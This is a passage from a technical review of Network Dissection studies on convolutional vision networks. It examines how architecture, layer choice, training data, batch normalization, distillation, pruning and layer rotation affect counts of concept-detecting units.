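- VGG stays ahead of AlexNet. A random half of VGG's units keeps at least half of its concepts on average, and half of VGG's count is already more than AlexNet's.
- VGG stays ahead of GoogLeNet, because sampling from GoogLeNet's wider layer can only lower a count that is already smaller.
- ResNet stays ahead of DenseNet for the same reason.

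Comparing ResNet with AlexNet requires more information, some of which comes from the object counts. On Places, ResNet has 774 object detector units for 84 objects. The expected number of distinct objects detected in a sample of 256 units is highest, at about 59, if the detectors are spread evenly, with about nine per object. If half of the objects have one detector each and the other half share the rest evenly, the expected number falls to about 43, close to AlexNet's 40. A more uneven distribution could bring it below AlexNet's.

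On ImageNet, the same two assumptions give ResNet counts of about 59 and 41, compared with AlexNet's 21. ResNet's lead for objects is therefore fairly secure on ImageNet but less secure on Places, where the correction reduces its count from 2.1 times AlexNet's to at most 1.5 times.

Whether ResNet stays ahead of VGG depends on how many units each concept has. The printed totals don't show this, but the dissection reports list the units under each label. For example, MIT CSAIL's report on AlexNet's conv5 after 2.4 million iterations lists six units for trees, five for grass and three for roads. The layer has 99 detectors for 61 concepts, and at least 31 concepts must have only one unit. A random half of the layer would keep at most about 39 of the 61 concepts. AlexNet has far fewer duplicates than ResNet, so shrinking both layers by the same factor would remove a larger share of AlexNet's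 concepts.

Rarefaction describes 256 random units from a trained ResNet, not a ResNet trained with only 256 units in its last block. The smaller network might have fewer duplicate units, in which case the correction would penalize wide layers too much. To check this, one could draw 256 of the 768 conv5 units in a widened AlexNet at random and compare the expected number of concepts with the number in the standard AlexNet. If the expected number is clearly lower, the correction overstates the advantage of width. The check would require no training, because the project page lists a report for each of the two widened networks in the published comparison, but it would still mix the effect of width with that of pooling.

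### Depth

Bau and colleagues observe that deeper architectures appear to allow greater interpretability. Comparing these five networks can't show whether depth or width is responsible, because both increase in the same order: AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNet, DenseNet. Depth and width each correctly predict which network has more unique detectors in eight of the ten possible pairs. Both fail on the same two, since VGG has more than GoogLeNet and ResNet has more than DenseNet. The claim that more layers produce more unique detectors is therefore only a guess about the cause of the ranking.

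Comparing layers within one network gives better evidence about depth, because every layer shares the same architecture and training. Zhou and colleagues dissected four networks trained on Places365, covering all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and selected layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. They found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of each network.

For AlexNet trained on Places205, they also break down the units by layer, including only those for which human raters accepted a written description. The table leaves out materials and parts.

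| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with an accepted description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colours fall from 63% of the accepted units in conv1 to 6% in conv5, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. Conv4 has the most object units, but it also has 50% more units in total than conv5. Object units make up 33% of all units in conv4 and 45% in conv5.

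The count of unique detectors also rises between layers. According to MIT's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, conv3 of the Places205 AlexNet has 101 detectors after 300,000 iterations, including nine for grass and seven for trees. Conv5 has 99 detectors in the later report, but they cover 61 concepts instead of 38. Conv5 is narrower than conv3, so width can't explain the increase. Longer training could explain part of it, because the two reports come from different points in the training run.

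This evidence supports the claim that object and scene detectors become more common in the later layers of a network, but it doesn't follow that a network with 152 layers will have more of them at its end than one with 16.

### Choosing the layer

The published ranking compares the networks at their last convolutional layer because, according to Bau and colleagues, detectors emerge most there. That may be less true of some architectures than others. The project page shows ten GoogLeNet units for its five example concepts. Seven come from inception_4e, an earlier block, and only three from inception_5b, the block used in the ranking. By contrast, all ten ResNet units come from its last block, as do nine of VGG's ten.

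A similar figure in the conference paper shows the two units with the highest IoU for each concept in each network. If the units on the project page were chosen the same way, most of GoogLeNet's best detectors for these concepts are outside the layer that determines its rank. The table gives the higher of the page's two IoUs for each concept.

| Concept | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
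| House | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Dog | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
| Train | 0.293 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
| Plant | 0.126 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Airplane | 0.172 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

GoogLeNet's best unit scores higher than VGG's for four of the five concepts, although VGG has more unique detectors. These five selected concepts can't change the ranking, which is based on a count over the whole concept set and ignores how far each unit exceeds the cutoff. But VGG's lead over GoogLeNet is specific to the last layer, and it could shrink or reverse if we compared each network at its best layer. A new comparison should therefore include at least two or three late layers of each network.

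### Map size, normalization and single training runs

The five networks also differ in the resolution of their activation maps and in whether they use batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training. The values below come from the architectures' standard definitions.

| Network | Map at the last convolutional layer | Share of the image per position | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
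| AlexNet | 13 × 13 | 0.6% | No |
| VGG-16 | 14 × 14 | 0.5% | No |
| GoogLeNet | 7 × 7 | 2.0% | No |
| ResNet-152 | 7 × 7 | 2.0% | Yes |
| DenseNet-161 | 7 × 7 | 2.0% | Yes |

Each position in a 7-by-7 map covers a 32-by-32-pixel square of a 224-by-224 photograph, so a unit that responds to a small object at a single position can mark a region much larger than the object. If the region fills the whole square and the object inside it measures 16 by 16 pixels, the IoU for that image is 256 / 1,024 = 0.25, well above the cutoff of 0.04. Such a unit can still pass despite the coarse map, but its IoU is much closer to the cutoff than it would be with a finer map, and errors on other images may then push it below.

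Coarse maps should therefore be a disadvantage for small concepts. ResNet and DenseNet have more unique detectors than VGG despite their coarser maps, so map size probably doesn't explain their lead. It could help explain why VGG has more unique detectors than GoogLeNet. Inception_4e, where most of GoogLeNet's displayed units are, has 14-by-14 maps like VGG's last layer. Running GoogLeNet on larger photographs could test this by producing finer maps, although the objects would also appear larger than in training.

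Batch normalization probably doesn't explain ResNet's and DenseNet's high counts, since it lowered the count when Bau and colleagues added it to AlexNet.

The comparison also uses only one trained network for each combination of architecture and training set. Bau and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting weights only for AlexNet, and the counts were similar. We therefore don't know how much the count for a second ResNet-152 would differ from the first. The gap between AlexNet and the top three networks would probably remain after retraining, because each of the three has more than twice AlexNet's count.

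ResNet's lead over DenseNet is harder to judge because it rests on only two trained networks of each design. If the designs were equally good, ResNet would still come out ahead on both ImageNet and Places a quarter of the time by chance. The two designs are the most closely matched in the ranking, with similar depth and width and the same map size and normalization. But without knowing the size of the gap or how much results vary between training runs, it is safer to treat the two as tied.

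### Vision transformers

The MIT group's ranking covers only convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which later became common for the same tasks, divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to exchange information between them. Tětková (2025) analysed four such networks. One learned from labelled images, CLIP from images paired with text, and DINOv2 from images without labels. The fourth, a masked autoencoder, learned to fill in hidden parts of an image. Each has 12 layers of 768 output units.

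*From Colors to Classes* (2025) reports that the number of concepts rose through the layers. Early layers tend to process simpler concepts and later ones more complex and diverse concepts, much as in AlexNet. Because every layer has 768 units, the rise can't be an effect of width. Width could affect a comparison between AlexNet's layers, which have between 96 and 384 units.

These counts cannot be used to rank the transformers against ResNet, because Tětková labelled the units with CLIP-Dissect, a later method that does not need pixel labels, and chose from the 20,000 most common words instead of Broden's 1,197 concepts. The probe images came from ImageNet as well as Broden. With a longer list of words, two units that would both count as "dog" in Broden can get different labels and add two concepts to the total instead of one.

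Someone could extend the original ranking by running Network Dissection directly on a transformer. If the transformer cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 16-by-16-pixel patches, a unit's values form a 14 × 14 map, the same size as VGG's. The thresholds and the IoU would work as before. The main difficulty is that attention lets a unit's value at one patch depend on any other part of the photograph. A unit might then respond to a dog but have its highest values over the background. Its IoU for "dog" would be low even if its response reliably indicated that the photograph contained one.

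## Comparing training data, objectives and regularization

Training can also change a network's count. Bau and colleagues tested this by keeping the architecture fixed, usually at AlexNet, and varying the training images, the task or a detail of the training procedure. Every AlexNet has the same number of conv5 units and the same map size, so width and resolution can't explain differences between AlexNets, as they can in the ranking of architectures.

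### Places and ImageNet

Networks trained on Places have more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, but the gap depends heavily on the architecture. In the object counts given earlier, training on Places instead of ImageNet almost doubles AlexNet's count but raises ResNet's by only 12%. ResNet's increase is nine objects, and with only one ResNet per training set, we can't tell whether it would remain if the networks were retrained.

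"Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations" attributes the higher count in networks trained on Places to the fact that a scene contains several objects, so a network that classifies scenes may benefit from detecting many of them. The set of concepts in Broden, the dataset used to label units, probably contributes too. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and a unit that separates terriers from spaniels helps with that task, but Broden labels both as "dog". Broden's many scene photographs may also favour networks trained on Places.

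Both versions of Places are also larger than ImageNet. Training one AlexNet on each dataset with the same number of images would remove this difference, but neither Network Dissection paper includes such a test.

Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence by fine-tuning trained networks on new data. When they fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet on Places365, its number of unique object detectors first fell and then kept rising. When they fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on Places365 on ImageNet, the number slowly fell. Each network kept its architecture and started from its own trained weights, so the new training set probably caused the changes. Because the first network's count fell before it rose, a count taken early in fine-tuning can be misleading.

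About half of the units kept their label, 139 of 256 when moving from ImageNet to Places and 135 of 256 in the other direction. These counts cover the whole layer, so they probably include units whose best label is below the IoU cutoff. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units whose labels changed in the first network by what the old and new concepts had in common.

| What the old and new concepts share | Units |
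|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear pattern | 8 |

During fine-tuning, one unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in Places categories such as pastures. The fine-tuned networks classify almost as accurately as networks trained from scratch, but their units still partly reflect the earlier training set. A comparison of two datasets should therefore use networks trained from scratch on each.

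### Training without labels

In self-supervised learning, the training signal comes from the images or videos themselves instead of from human labels. Zhou and colleagues dissected 12 such networks. The training tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made from image patches, ordering video frames, filling in missing regions, colouring grey photographs and predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame. Eleven of the networks used AlexNet or a close variant, and one was based on VGG.

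These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and none had as many unique detectors as the AlexNet trained on Places365. The detectors differed between tasks. The sound network, which may need to recognize people and cars as sources of sound, had some object and part detectors. So did the puzzle network, which has to fit the parts of objects together.

The colourization network had almost no colour detectors. It receives grey images, so a unit can respond to green only indirectly, for instance by responding to grass. Bau and colleagues take the lack of colour detectors as a sign that units represent concepts the task requires, but colouring a photograph correctly also requires some idea of which things are green. We can therefore learn little from this result about what the task requires, though it is a useful check on the method. Finding many colour detectors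 in a network that receives no colour would have been a reason to distrust the method's labels.

Differences in training data also weaken the comparison between supervised and self-supervised networks. Some networks learned from video and others from still images, so the objective was not the only difference. Bau and colleagues examined only conv5, so they would have missed object detectors in a self-supervised network's earlier layers. The self-supervised tasks date from 2015 to 2017, before much stronger methods such as DINOv2, so the result may not hold for self-supervised learning in general.

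Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to caption photographs by passing its features to an LSTM, a network that produces text one word at a time. Many object detectors emerged in the ResNet's last convolutional layer, which suggests that networks can learn such detectors from captions instead of class labels. They didn't compare it with a ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs with another objective, so the experiment can't separate the effect of captions from that of the images or the architecture.

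### Transfer accuracy

Bau and colleagues found that networks with more unique object detectors tended to give higher accuracy on another task, recognizing human actions in the action40 dataset. For each network, they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that scores each class by a weighted sum of its inputs, on the activations of the last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency on two scene datasets, indoor67 and sun397, and on the object dataset caltech256.

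The papers show the relationship as scatter plots without giving a correlation coefficient. In the plots, supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters, with the supervised networks higher on both axes. Two such clusters produce a strong correlation even if the count predicts nothing within either of them. Suppose the clusters are equally large, their centres are d standard deviations apart on both axes, and there is no correlation inside them. The overall correlation is then

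r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

This gives 0.5 for d = 2 and 0.8 for d = 4. The plots may therefore show only that labelled training improves both the count and the features. Width may also contribute, since ResNet gives the classifier far more features than AlexNet does and has more chances to match concepts.

The best network on action40 was the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, although it had fewer unique object detectors than the one trained on Places365. Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy also depends on how well the detected concepts suit the new task. Results on the other datasets support this, since networks trained on Places did better on the scene datasets and networks trained on ImageNet did better on caltech256. If two networks have similar counts, their training images are probably a better guide to transfer accuracy than the counts.

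### Repeats, training length and dropout

To study the training procedure, Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on Places205 as a baseline and changed one thing at a time. They trained three repeats from new random weights, one variant without dropout, and another with batch normalization at every convolutional layer.

| Variant | Accuracy on Places205 | Effect on the detectors |
|---|---|---|
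| Three repeats | About 50.0% | Similar number of detector units and unique detectors |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| Batch normalization | 50.5% | Far fewer detectors |

The close agreement between the repeats matters for every other comparison, because a difference between two networks is informative only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same network. The papers show the counts as bars, so the spread can't be calculated exactly. The repeats also cover only AlexNet on one training set.

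Training length matters mainly at the start. Object and part detectors begin to appear after about 10,000 iterations of 256 images each, slightly more than one pass through Places205. The baseline stops at 300,000 iterations, or about 32 passes. Some units settle much earlier, including one that already detected snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass. Others change their label during training, such as two units that detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes. Bau and colleagues found no general progression from texture or material detectors to object detectors.

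An undertrained network can have less than half the concept-aligned units it would eventually have, as the dissection reports described earlier show. Once the count levels off, the exact stopping point matters little.

Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training, which keeps a network from relying too much on any one of them. AlexNet uses it only in the fully connected layers above the convolutional ones. Removing it still increased the number of texture detectors in conv5 and decreased the number of object detectors, so a change in one part of a network can alter the count in another. Neither paper explains why the two categories moved in opposite directions. The result is also a good reason to report each category separately, because a gain in textures can hide a loss of objects in the total.

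### Batch normalization

Adding batch normalization lowered AlexNet's count markedly while accuracy rose by half a percentage point. Bau and colleagues use this result to argue that other properties besides accuracy are worth measuring. They suggest that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which makes it easy for the network to rotate the axes of its activation space during training. Each unit in a rotated layer is a mixture of the original units. When they randomly rotated conv5 in an ordinary AlexNet, it lost 80% of its unique detectors.

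The formula for batch normalization shows which part of this explanation is possible. For a channel k with value xₖ at some position, the output is

yₖ = γₖ (xₖ − μₖ) / σₖ + βₖ

Here μₖ and σₖ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γₖ and βₖ are numbers the network learns. After training, all four are constants, so each channel is shifted and rescaled independently of the others.

Shifting and positive rescaling can't change which positions are in the channel's top 0.5%. Suppose a unit has an activation threshold of 4, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, with scale γ = 1.5 and shift β = 0.2. The threshold becomes 1.5 × (4 − 1) / 2 + 0.2 = 2.45. A position with the value 5 becomes 3.2 and stays above the threshold, while one with the value 3 becomes 1.7 and stays below it. Enlarging the map doesn't change this, because bilinear interpolation takes weighted averages whose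 weights add up to one, so the mask and the IoU stay the same.

There are two exceptions. A negative γ reverses the order of the unit's values. A shift can also change which values become zero, because the network normally sets negative values to zero after normalization. This slightly alters the edges of the active regions and has a larger effect if fewer than 0.5% of the positions stay positive.

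Whitening in the strict sense removes the correlations between channels by multiplying their values by a matrix, which mixes the channels and can change what each one detects. Standard batch normalization doesn't mix channels, so its effect on the count must come almost entirely from the weights the network learns when trained with it.

Bau and colleagues' explanation could still be right about learning, since rescaled activations might make it easier for training to move towards mixed units. But the network still sets negative values to zero separately in each channel. Rotating the activations before this step would change what the network computes, so the individual channels keep a special role. Batch normalization also treats each channel separately, so it isn't obvious why it would favor mixed units.

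Neither paper reports randomly rotating conv5 of the batch-normalized AlexNet, which would test whether training had already mixed concepts across units. If it had, the random rotation should barely change the count. Another steep drop would mean that the units still match concepts better than random directions do, and that something else lowered the count.

Another untested possibility is that batch normalization spreads concepts over more units. Without it, a few units with large activations can dominate the next layer. Batch normalization makes the units' scales more similar, so the network might use many weak signals for a concept instead of one strong one. Each unit would then match the concept less well, although the layer as a whole would contain the same information.

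The results can also depend on whether the activation maps are taken before or after normalization, which the papers don't specify. If γ is negative for a unit and the software reads its map before normalization, the software will mark the positions where that unit has the least influence on the next layer. Anyone repeating the experiment should take the maps after normalization and after the step that removes negative values.

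The evidence on batch normalization comes from one AlexNet trained with it and four trained without it, the baseline and its three repeats. Even if batch normalization had no effect, the network trained with it would have a one-in-five chance of ranking last. The result is convincing only because the drop in interpretability is large compared with the differences between the repeats.

ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 both use batch normalization, yet they have the most unique detectors of the five architectures. This is consistent with the AlexNet result, because a ResNet without batch normalization might score even higher, but it makes a very large general effect unlikely. If batch normalization removed 80% of the detectors, as a random rotation does in AlexNet, then the Places ResNet, which has detectors for 84 object classes, would have them for about 420 without it, or 72% of the object classes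 in Broden.

We can conclude that batch normalization lowered the count in this AlexNet, but testing whether it does so in other architectures requires pairs of networks that differ only in batch normalization. VGG-16 is a convenient choice because the PyTorch library offers versions trained on ImageNet with and without it.

### Later studies of training methods

Other papers have since used Network Dissection to study how changes in training affect interpretability. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) examined networks with most of their weights removed. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) penalized filters for being similar to each other. *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trained small networks to imitate larger ones. *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data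 Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (Won, Bae and Kim, 2023) compared networks trained on combinations of images.

| Study | Network | Training runs per setting | IoU cutoff | What the study counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and Bau | ResNet-50 | 3 | 0.05 | Detector units and distinct concepts |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | No repeats reported | 0.04 | Detector units, called "unique detectors" |
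| Han and colleagues | Mainly ResNet-18 | 3 | 0.05 | All detectors, and units that match only one concept |
| Won and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1 | 0.04 | Distinct concepts |

The counts are not comparable across these studies. Wang and colleagues find 346 detector units in the last block of an ordinary ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, while Han and colleagues find 267 in theirs. This gap of 79 is larger than the effect of most of the training methods studied. Much of it is probably due to the studies' different cutoffs.

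### Pruning

Pruning removes weights that a network can do without. Frankle and Bau considered whether pruning would leave the number of concept-aligned units unchanged, raise it by removing clutter, or lower it by forcing the network to compress several concepts into one unit.

They removed 20% of the weights of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, retrained the network and repeated the process. The paper says they removed the weights with the highest magnitudes, but this is probably a slip, because the pruning methods it cites remove those with the lowest. The pruned networks still had all 2,048 units in the last block, so differences in width do not affect the comparison.

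In all three training runs, the number of detector units and the number of distinct concepts stayed about the same until the network also began to lose accuracy. The abstract puts this point at more than 90% of the weights removed, but in the results the decline begins once less than 16.8% of the weights remain, a level reached after eight rounds of pruning (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168). The corresponding figure of 83.2% removed is safer to cite. Concepts for objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear under heavier pruning.

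Individual units can change even when the count stays stable. After 89% of the weights were removed, nearly 80% of the original detector units were still detectors, and about 70% of those detected the same concept. Only about 56% of the original detectors therefore still detected their original concept. Other units in the layer must have become detectors and replaced some of those that were lost.

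Frankle and Bau note that removing whole filters, which also removes units, might give different results. Their choice to retrain almost from the beginning might also have affected the results, because it gives the network more freedom to learn new detectors than brief fine-tuning would.

### Orthogonal filters

Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that pushes a layer's filters towards being orthogonal, so that their responses overlap less. On ImageNet, this reduced ResNet-34's error rate from 26.70% to 25.87%. They then counted the units with an IoU of at least 0.04 in each block.

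| Block | Units | Detector units, ordinary network | Detector units, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 64 | 6 | 6 |
| conv3 | 128 | 13 | 14 |
| conv4 | 256 | 47 | 57 |
| conv5 | 512 | 346 | 365 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty reduces redundancy, but their count can't show this because it includes multiple units that match the same concept. Testing the claim requires counting distinct concepts, which they could do with the same unit labels.

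The difference is also small. If each of the 512 units in conv5 were independently and equally likely to become a detector, the difference between two training runs would have a standard deviation of roughly 15 units, so a gain of 19 would not be unusual even without the penalty. The gain of ten in conv4 is also close to its expected standard deviation of about nine. Real units are not independent, so only repeated training could show how much the count varies, but these figures are only weak evidence that the penalty helps.

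### Distillation and label smoothing

In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns from the output of a "teacher" as well as from the correct labels. For a photograph of a border collie, the teacher may give some probability to other dog breeds and almost none to "valley". Han and colleagues argue that these similarities between classes help the student learn what dogs have in common, and so produce better dog detectors.

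They compared distillation with label smoothing, which takes some probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. For an image of a dog, a smoothed label gives "valley" as much probability as another breed of dog. If their explanation is right, distillation should raise the number of concept-aligned units and label smoothing should not.

The student was a ResNet-18 and the teacher was a ResNet-34, both trained on ImageNet. In self-distillation, the teacher was also a ResNet-18. The table shows averages over three training runs for the last block, which has 512 units.

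| Training | Object | Scene | Part | Texture | All detectors | "Unique" detectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 146 | 41 | 22 | 60 | 275 | 162 | 69.94% |
| Label smoothing | 107 | 45 | 11 | 51 | 219 | 153 | 70.13% |
| Distillation | 155 | 74 | 15 | 65 | 312 | 166 | 70.80% |
| Self-distillation | 173 | 46 | 22 | 69 | 316 | 169 | 70.63% |

Distillation increased the number of detectors by 37, or 13%. Scene detectors increased by 33 and object detectors by only nine, while part detectors decreased. Han and colleagues' explanation emphasizes objects, so it fits self-distillation better, where objects make up 27 of the 41 additional detectors.

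The column of "unique" detectors should be read with care because the term is defined in two ways. Han and colleagues define a unique detector as a unit that matches only one concept, whereas Bau and colleagues count distinct concepts. Han and colleagues' results for a wider network also suggest that they are not counting distinct concepts. They report 602 unique detectors for an ordinary ResNet-50, which would cover about half of Broden's 1,197 concepts if each detector matched a different concept.

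By that definition, distillation added only four units that match a single concept and lowered their share of all detectors from 59% to 53%. Label smoothing raised that share to 70%. A reader who wants units with one clear meaning could therefore prefer the network trained with label smoothing, even though it has the fewest detectors.

Label smoothing lowered the total count while slightly raising accuracy, much as batch normalization did in AlexNet. Higher accuracy also did not always come with more detectors when Han and colleagues varied the settings for distillation, including the temperature, which controls how evenly the teacher's probabilities are spread. With equal weight on the teacher and the labels, the most accurate student was trained at a temperature of 1 and had only 277 detectors, hardly more than without distillation. Raising the temperature to 16 gave 343 detectors but lowered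 accuracy from 71.17% to 70.85%.

All 12 combinations of settings gave more detectors than training on labels alone, though some by small margins. Three of the 12 gave fewer "unique" detectors. Han and colleagues also varied the active share from 0.1% to 1% and the IoU cutoff from 0.01 to 0.05, and distillation still gave more detectors in every case. The increase in total detectors is therefore unlikely to depend on one choice of threshold. Han and colleagues report only averages over the three runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

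The evidence for their explanation is mixed. The count rises with temperature, which supports it, because a higher temperature makes the similarities between classes more visible to the student. They also measured how evenly each network spreads its probability within groups of similar classes, and found almost no difference between the network trained on labels (2.899) and the distilled one (2.904). But that distilled network had a temperature of 1, the setting that barely raised the count, so the measurement can't explain the larger increases at higher temperatures.

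Distillation also increased the number of detectors in other architectures, but by very different amounts. ResNet-34 went from 267 to 329 detectors, ResNet-50 from 1,008 to 1,196, and EfficientNet-B2 from 129 to 882. The large increase for EfficientNet-B2 may reflect a problem in training or measuring the version without distillation. The networks' accuracies would help to check this, but Han and colleagues do not list them alongside the counts.

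Other measures of interpretability don't all agree with the count. Han and colleagues found that distilled networks also scored higher on DiffROAR, which tests whether the pixels that appear important to a network carry information about the task. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 with five combinations of settings and measured whether the pixels that most influenced the student's answer were in the right part of the image. On their fine-grained measure, every distilled student did worse than the same network trained without a teacher. They also found that the weight given to the teacher mattered far more than the temperature. The studies use different teachers, students and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but having more detectors doesn't guarantee better explanations of individual predictions.

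### Mixing training images

Mixed-sample augmentation creates new training images by combining two images and their labels. One method, SaliencyMix, cuts a patch that is likely to contain the main object from one photograph and pastes it into another. Won and colleagues compared publicly released ResNet-50 networks trained with different mixed-sample methods. They counted distinct concepts in the last layer, using an active share of 1% and labels from a segmentation model instead of Broden's human labels.

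SaliencyMix had the lowest count in every concept category. Won and colleagues show the counts only in a bar chart and use one network per method, so the exact gaps and the variation between training runs are unknown. One unusually poor training run could lower the counts in all categories together, so being last in every category is weaker evidence than it may seem. Released networks may also differ in other training settings, such as the number of passes through the data.

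The original study used the count alongside two other measures, agreement with human judgements and faithfulness to the network's own behaviour. The revised version from June 2025, *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks*, focuses on attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the network's answer. Establishing an effect on unique detectors would require training several ResNet-50s with each method, keeping all other settings the same.

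## Testing whether single units matter by rotating the layer

All the comparisons so far rely on the assumption that it makes sense to label single units. If Szegedy and colleagues were right that random mixtures of units are just as meaningful, the number of unique detectors depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating a layer, which mixes all its units, and counting the unique detectors again.

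Rotating the layer tests two explanations for why some units match concepts. The first is that meaningful directions are everywhere in the activation space, so almost any weighted mixture of units would match a concept. The second is that such matches are unusual and training favours the unit axes, also called the natural basis. Random mixtures should match about as many concepts as the units do, though different ones, if the first explanation is right, and fewer if the second is.

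### Rotating conv5

Write f(x) for the list of 256 values that AlexNet's conv5 produces at one position in an image. Bau and colleagues multiply it by a 256-by-256 orthogonal matrix Q, whose rows all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The new unit i is then

rᵢ(x) = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ fⱼ(x)

The same rotation Q applies at every position in every image. Because QᵀQ is the identity matrix, Q preserves all lengths and angles in the activation space. An arbitrary matrix could shrink some directions almost to zero, and the count might then fall only because information was lost.

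To draw Q, they fill a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and apply the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which turns its columns one by one into perpendicular vectors of length one. With a fixed sign convention, this makes every rotation equally likely. A typical weight in Q has an absolute value of about 1/16, or 0.06, so each new unit contains a little of almost every old one. They then compute new activation thresholds and count unique detectors as usual.

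In an AlexNet trained on Places205, the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. At least by this measure, that is strong evidence against the idea that arbitrary directions in a layer are as meaningful as its single units.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer partway. A rotation Q in 256 dimensions turns 128 separate planes, each by its own angle. The fractional power Q^α turns each plane by α times that angle, so α = 0 leaves the layer unchanged and α = 1 gives the full rotation. A Schur decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, finds the planes. The papers don't list the resulting weights, but for a random Q, a new unit's average weight on its original unit is about sin(πα)/(πα).

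| α | Average weight on the original unit | Typical weight on each other unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 |

The number of unique detectors fell gradually as α increased, which makes sense if directions close to a unit still match that unit's concept.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and the count fell for both. It fell further for the Places365 network, which they attribute to its higher starting count. They show the results only as a chart, but the repeats make it unlikely that the original drop came from one unusual rotation matrix. Both papers test rotation only on AlexNet's conv5, so the 80% figure may not apply to ResNet or the other architectures in the ranking.

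The rotated layer also helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated unit for the same concept. For most concepts, the single unit had a higher IoU and more consistent top images. For "head", the rotated unit's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the single unit's. Judging a direction by the few images that activate it most strongly can therefore make it look more precise than it is.

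*Feature Visualization* (2017) studied GoogLeNet by optimizing images to activate a unit or direction. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units. This fits both the earlier impression and the drop in the count after rotation.

### Why classification doesn't suffer

Write the whole network as g(f(x)), where g stands for all the layers after conv5. Define a new upper part g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), which first undoes the rotation. Then

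g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The network with the rotated layer gives the same output as the original network for every image. Two networks can therefore classify identically while one has five times as many unique detectors as the other.

This proves that a suitable upper part exists, but not that training would find it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it would, using an AlexNet trained on Places365. They froze everything up to pool5, reset the three fully connected layers above it to random weights and retrained those layers, once with the pool5 activations rotated and once without.

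| Network | Accuracy on Places365 |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50.3% |
| Retrained without rotation | 51.9% |
| Retrained with rotation | 51.7% |

Each condition has only one reported result, so the difference of 0.2 percentage points is too small to mean much. The first retrained layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so its weights can undo the rotation.

The result depends on where the rotation happens. Zhou and colleagues rotated activations after the step that sets negative values to zero. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the values before this step. They used a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. After rotating a layer, they froze it and retrained the layers above.

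Retraining could not undo this rotation, and accuracy fell significantly, especially when deeper layers were rotated. Rotating and freezing one layer after another produced an error similar to that of a network whose frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Setting negative values to zero discards information, and rotating the layer before this step changes which information is discarded from what the network learned. The unit axes therefore matter to how the network computes its answer, even though a rotation after this step leaves the answer unchanged.

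Brown and colleagues also found that separately trained networks don't converge on the same axes. They found the best one-to-one matching between the units of two networks and measured the correlation between matched units. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed this correlation. For all but the narrowest networks, it was lower after training than between two untrained networks. Yet Bau and colleagues' retrained AlexNets had similar numbers of unique detectors, so networks can have similar counts even when their individual units don't match. A study that follows particular units across networks needs to keep the axes comparable. Brown and colleagues achieved much closer matches by giving both networks the same frozen early blocks.

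### How much would a perfect layer lose?

A layer can lose many unique detectors under rotation even if the individual detectors don't get worse. The papers don't include the following calculation or its results.

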